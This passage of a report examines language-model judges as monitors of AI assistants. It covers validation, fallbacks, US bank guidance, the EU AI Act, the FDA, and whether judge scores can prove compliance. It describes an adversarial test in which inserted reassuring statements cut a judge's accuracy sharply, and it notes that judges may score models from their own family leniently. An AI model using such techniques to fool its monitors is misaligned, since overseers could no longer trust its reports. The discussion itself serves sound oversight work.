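| Fallback | If the judge stops working or fails validation, a code check looks for wrong numbers of days, reviewers read a larger random sample, and the register marks the failure rate as out of date |

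The stated purpose and limits matter because even a sound model can be risky if people misuse it. For example, a company that has validated its judge on refund questions might also use it on warranty questions, where nobody has measured its errors.

Independent validation of a judge requires objectivity and authority as well as a separate team. The Federal Reserve describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who are objective and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. If managers who receive bonuses for a low failure rate also choose the judge, they have an incentive to prefer a lenient one. The person who validates the judge should be able to stop its use.

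The guidance also recommends assessing the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. A judge and an assistant that run on the same language model are a clear example. A company that buys its judge from a vendor still needs to validate it, even if the vendor won't reveal its training data or methods. The company can do this by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels.

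Validating a judge once is not enough if it later changes. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that a US bank supervisor recognises this problem in AI systems whose behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or changes by outside suppliers.

The fallback is easy to neglect because a judge that has failed silently raises no flags, just like a working judge that has found no problems. At a flag rate of 4%, the first judge in the illustration raises about 170 flags an hour on average, so an hour of normal traffic without a flag should trigger an alert. The company also needs records that let it undo the judge's mistakes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists measures banks should consider for AI systems, including procedures to suspend a system or reverse harm, and records detailed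 enough to reconstruct significant actions. If a faulty judge withheld refunds all morning, staff would need such records to find and release them.

### US banking guidance after SR 11-7

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main US guidance on these controls for the next 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance, SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve says "supersedes and replaces" SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the OCC's version of the 2011 text.

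The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their own risk management and governance. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

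With this exclusion, the guidance would cover only part of a bank's monitoring system. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A conventional classifier that gives each conversation a probability of failure would probably count. A fixed rule that checks refund limits would not, because it is deterministic. The language-model judge that reads the conversations the classifier sends it is excluded because it is generative AI, even though it may be the hardest part to validate.

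Critics and officials disagree about how much this matters. American Banker argued that the guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially concerns about AI agents. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

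In practice, examiners kept asking banks about their use of AI. Unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said in June that the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, instead of writing new rules for AI. By October, according to sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), regulators were asking how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions and how they would shut an agent down. A bank that uses a judge to read complete traces could answer some of these questions, but it would also have to explain how it checks the judge.

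The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its 16 components include performance monitoring, testing, documentation, and internal audit with independent challenge.

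The OCC's framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure instead of technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors examiners may consider, such as whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much the system does on its own and how sensitive its data are. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers but prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.

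Legal 500 describes a tier system that places real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and customer messages that an agent initiates in the second. By the same reasoning, a judge that can release a hold on a suspicious payment should probably have stricter controls than one that scores the tone of old conversations.

None of this requires a bank to use a judge or makes a judge's results sufficient. Steptoe notes that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

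The UK takes a broader approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs and does not exclude generative AI. A judge that returns "FLAG" or "NO FLAG" could therefore count as a model, in which case the regulator would expect the bank to add it to its model inventory, classify its risk and validate it. The statement applies to UK banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent.

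### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, unlike the US guidance, is binding law, but its main monitoring duties cover only high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, while a retailer's refund assistant probably isn't.

Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use can be both.

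| | Provider (Article 72) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Purpose | Evaluate whether the system continues to comply with the Act's requirements | Detect risks during use and give the provider relevant information |
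| People and records | Include the monitoring plan in the technical documentation | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep automatic logs for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Correct the system and report serious incidents under other articles of the Act | Inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use if the system may present a risk as the Act defines it |

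These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In May, Dussert described a postponement to 2 December 2027 as still awaiting formal adoption. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

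Articles 26 and 72 neither require nor forbid automated judges, and neither article makes a judge's verdict proof of compliance. A provider could use a judge to analyse performance data under Article 72, as long as the analysis served the article's purpose. A deployer could use one to help with monitoring under Article 26, but could not assign human oversight to it, because the article requires a person.

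Using a judge may also make it harder for a deployer to say that it was unaware of a problem. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk has to act. Suppose a judge raised 50 accurate flags about the same dangerous fault and nobody read them for a month. An authority might well ask why the deployer hadn't acted, though a court would have to decide whether unread flags gave the deployer reason to think there was a risk.

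### The FDA's approach to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make to a device's AI model, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

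This FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer can choose not to submit a plan, so Li and colleagues overstate it when they write that it mandates ongoing evaluation of adaptive AI. The FDA has not settled on a method for monitoring devices in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real-world conditions.

The FDA does not prescribe language-model judges for either purpose. If a manufacturer used one to test an update, it would have to account for the judge's errors. Suppose the manufacturer's plan allowed an update only if fewer than 1% of answers were unsafe. If the judge missed 40% of unsafe answers and raised no false alarms, an update could pass with a true rate as high as about 1.7%.

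### Can a score establish compliance?

Dussert proposes using judge scores to determine continuously whether a system complies with the rules, as well as to monitor it. The proposal responds to a real weakness of audits, which assess a system at one moment. Customers may later ask things nobody anticipated, and the system can then break a rule although its code hasn't changed. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that the original assessment still holds, and points out that Article 9 of the AI Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life.

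In GovLLM, each use of AI has a profile of criteria, such as transparency and data protection. For every response, a judge gives each criterion a score s between 0 and 1, and the software combines them using weights w that add up to 1:

compliance score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

A weighted sum lets a good transparency score offset a bad privacy score. Dussert therefore adds a minimum score for each criterion, and the software stops sending requests to a model that falls below any of them. If the judges disagree by more than a set amount, the software refers the matter to a person.

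The objection to treating a language-model judge's score as proof of compliance is that compliance is a legal conclusion, and the score is only evidence about conduct. For a finding of compliance, someone with the authority to decide has to establish what happened, interpret the law and apply it, and the company can usually contest the result. A judge model that gives a response 0.8 for data protection has done at most part of this. A minimum score of 0.8 also has no legal meaning of its own, because the law doesn't generally permit a company to break it in 20% of cases.

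An average score can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose 20 of 100,000 conversations disclose a customer's private information, and a judge correctly gives those 20 a privacy score of 0 and the other 99,980 a score of 1. The average is 0.9998, which would meet almost any minimum, although 20 customers may have legal claims.

Compliance with many duties also leaves no evidence in a conversation. A judge that reads traces can't determine whether the person assigned to oversee the system has the training and authority that Article 26 requires. An inspector would need training records and interviews to check this.

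Companies also have an incentive to improve their scores without improving their conduct. In an adversarial test of the financial-promotions judge described earlier, Sarkar added reassuring statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to promotions that broke the UK's duty to deliver good outcomes for customers. The judge's accuracy on that duty fell from 74% to 27%, although it stayed at 92% on the rule that promotions must be fair, clear and not misleading. The test used only 28 altered promotions across the two requirements, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

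GovLLM could create a similar problem without anyone intending it, because it uses accumulated scores to decide which model answers customers. If two models comply equally well but the judge scores one more leniently, perhaps because that model is from the same family as the judge, the software will favour it.

Referring cases to a person is a sensible safeguard, but it catches errors only when the judges disagree. Dussert treats agreement among judges as a sign that the evaluation is reliable and needs no human intervention. Unanimous judges can still be wrong, as Kohli's panel sometimes was, so such a system would also need people to audit a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

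The scores are still useful despite this objection. An annual audit may also miss most of what a system does, and a regulator who refused all statistical evidence would often have to rely on complaints. A sudden fall in a privacy score is a good reason to investigate, and a long record of corrected failure rates, with intervals and confirmed cases, is much better evidence than a certificate from the day of release. Dussert's argument for continuous measurement is therefore stronger than the argument for calling the result compliance. A more defensible report to a regulator would list the confirmed disclosures and give an upper limit on the number the company may have missed. A named person who can explain the legal conclusion would be responsible for drawing it.
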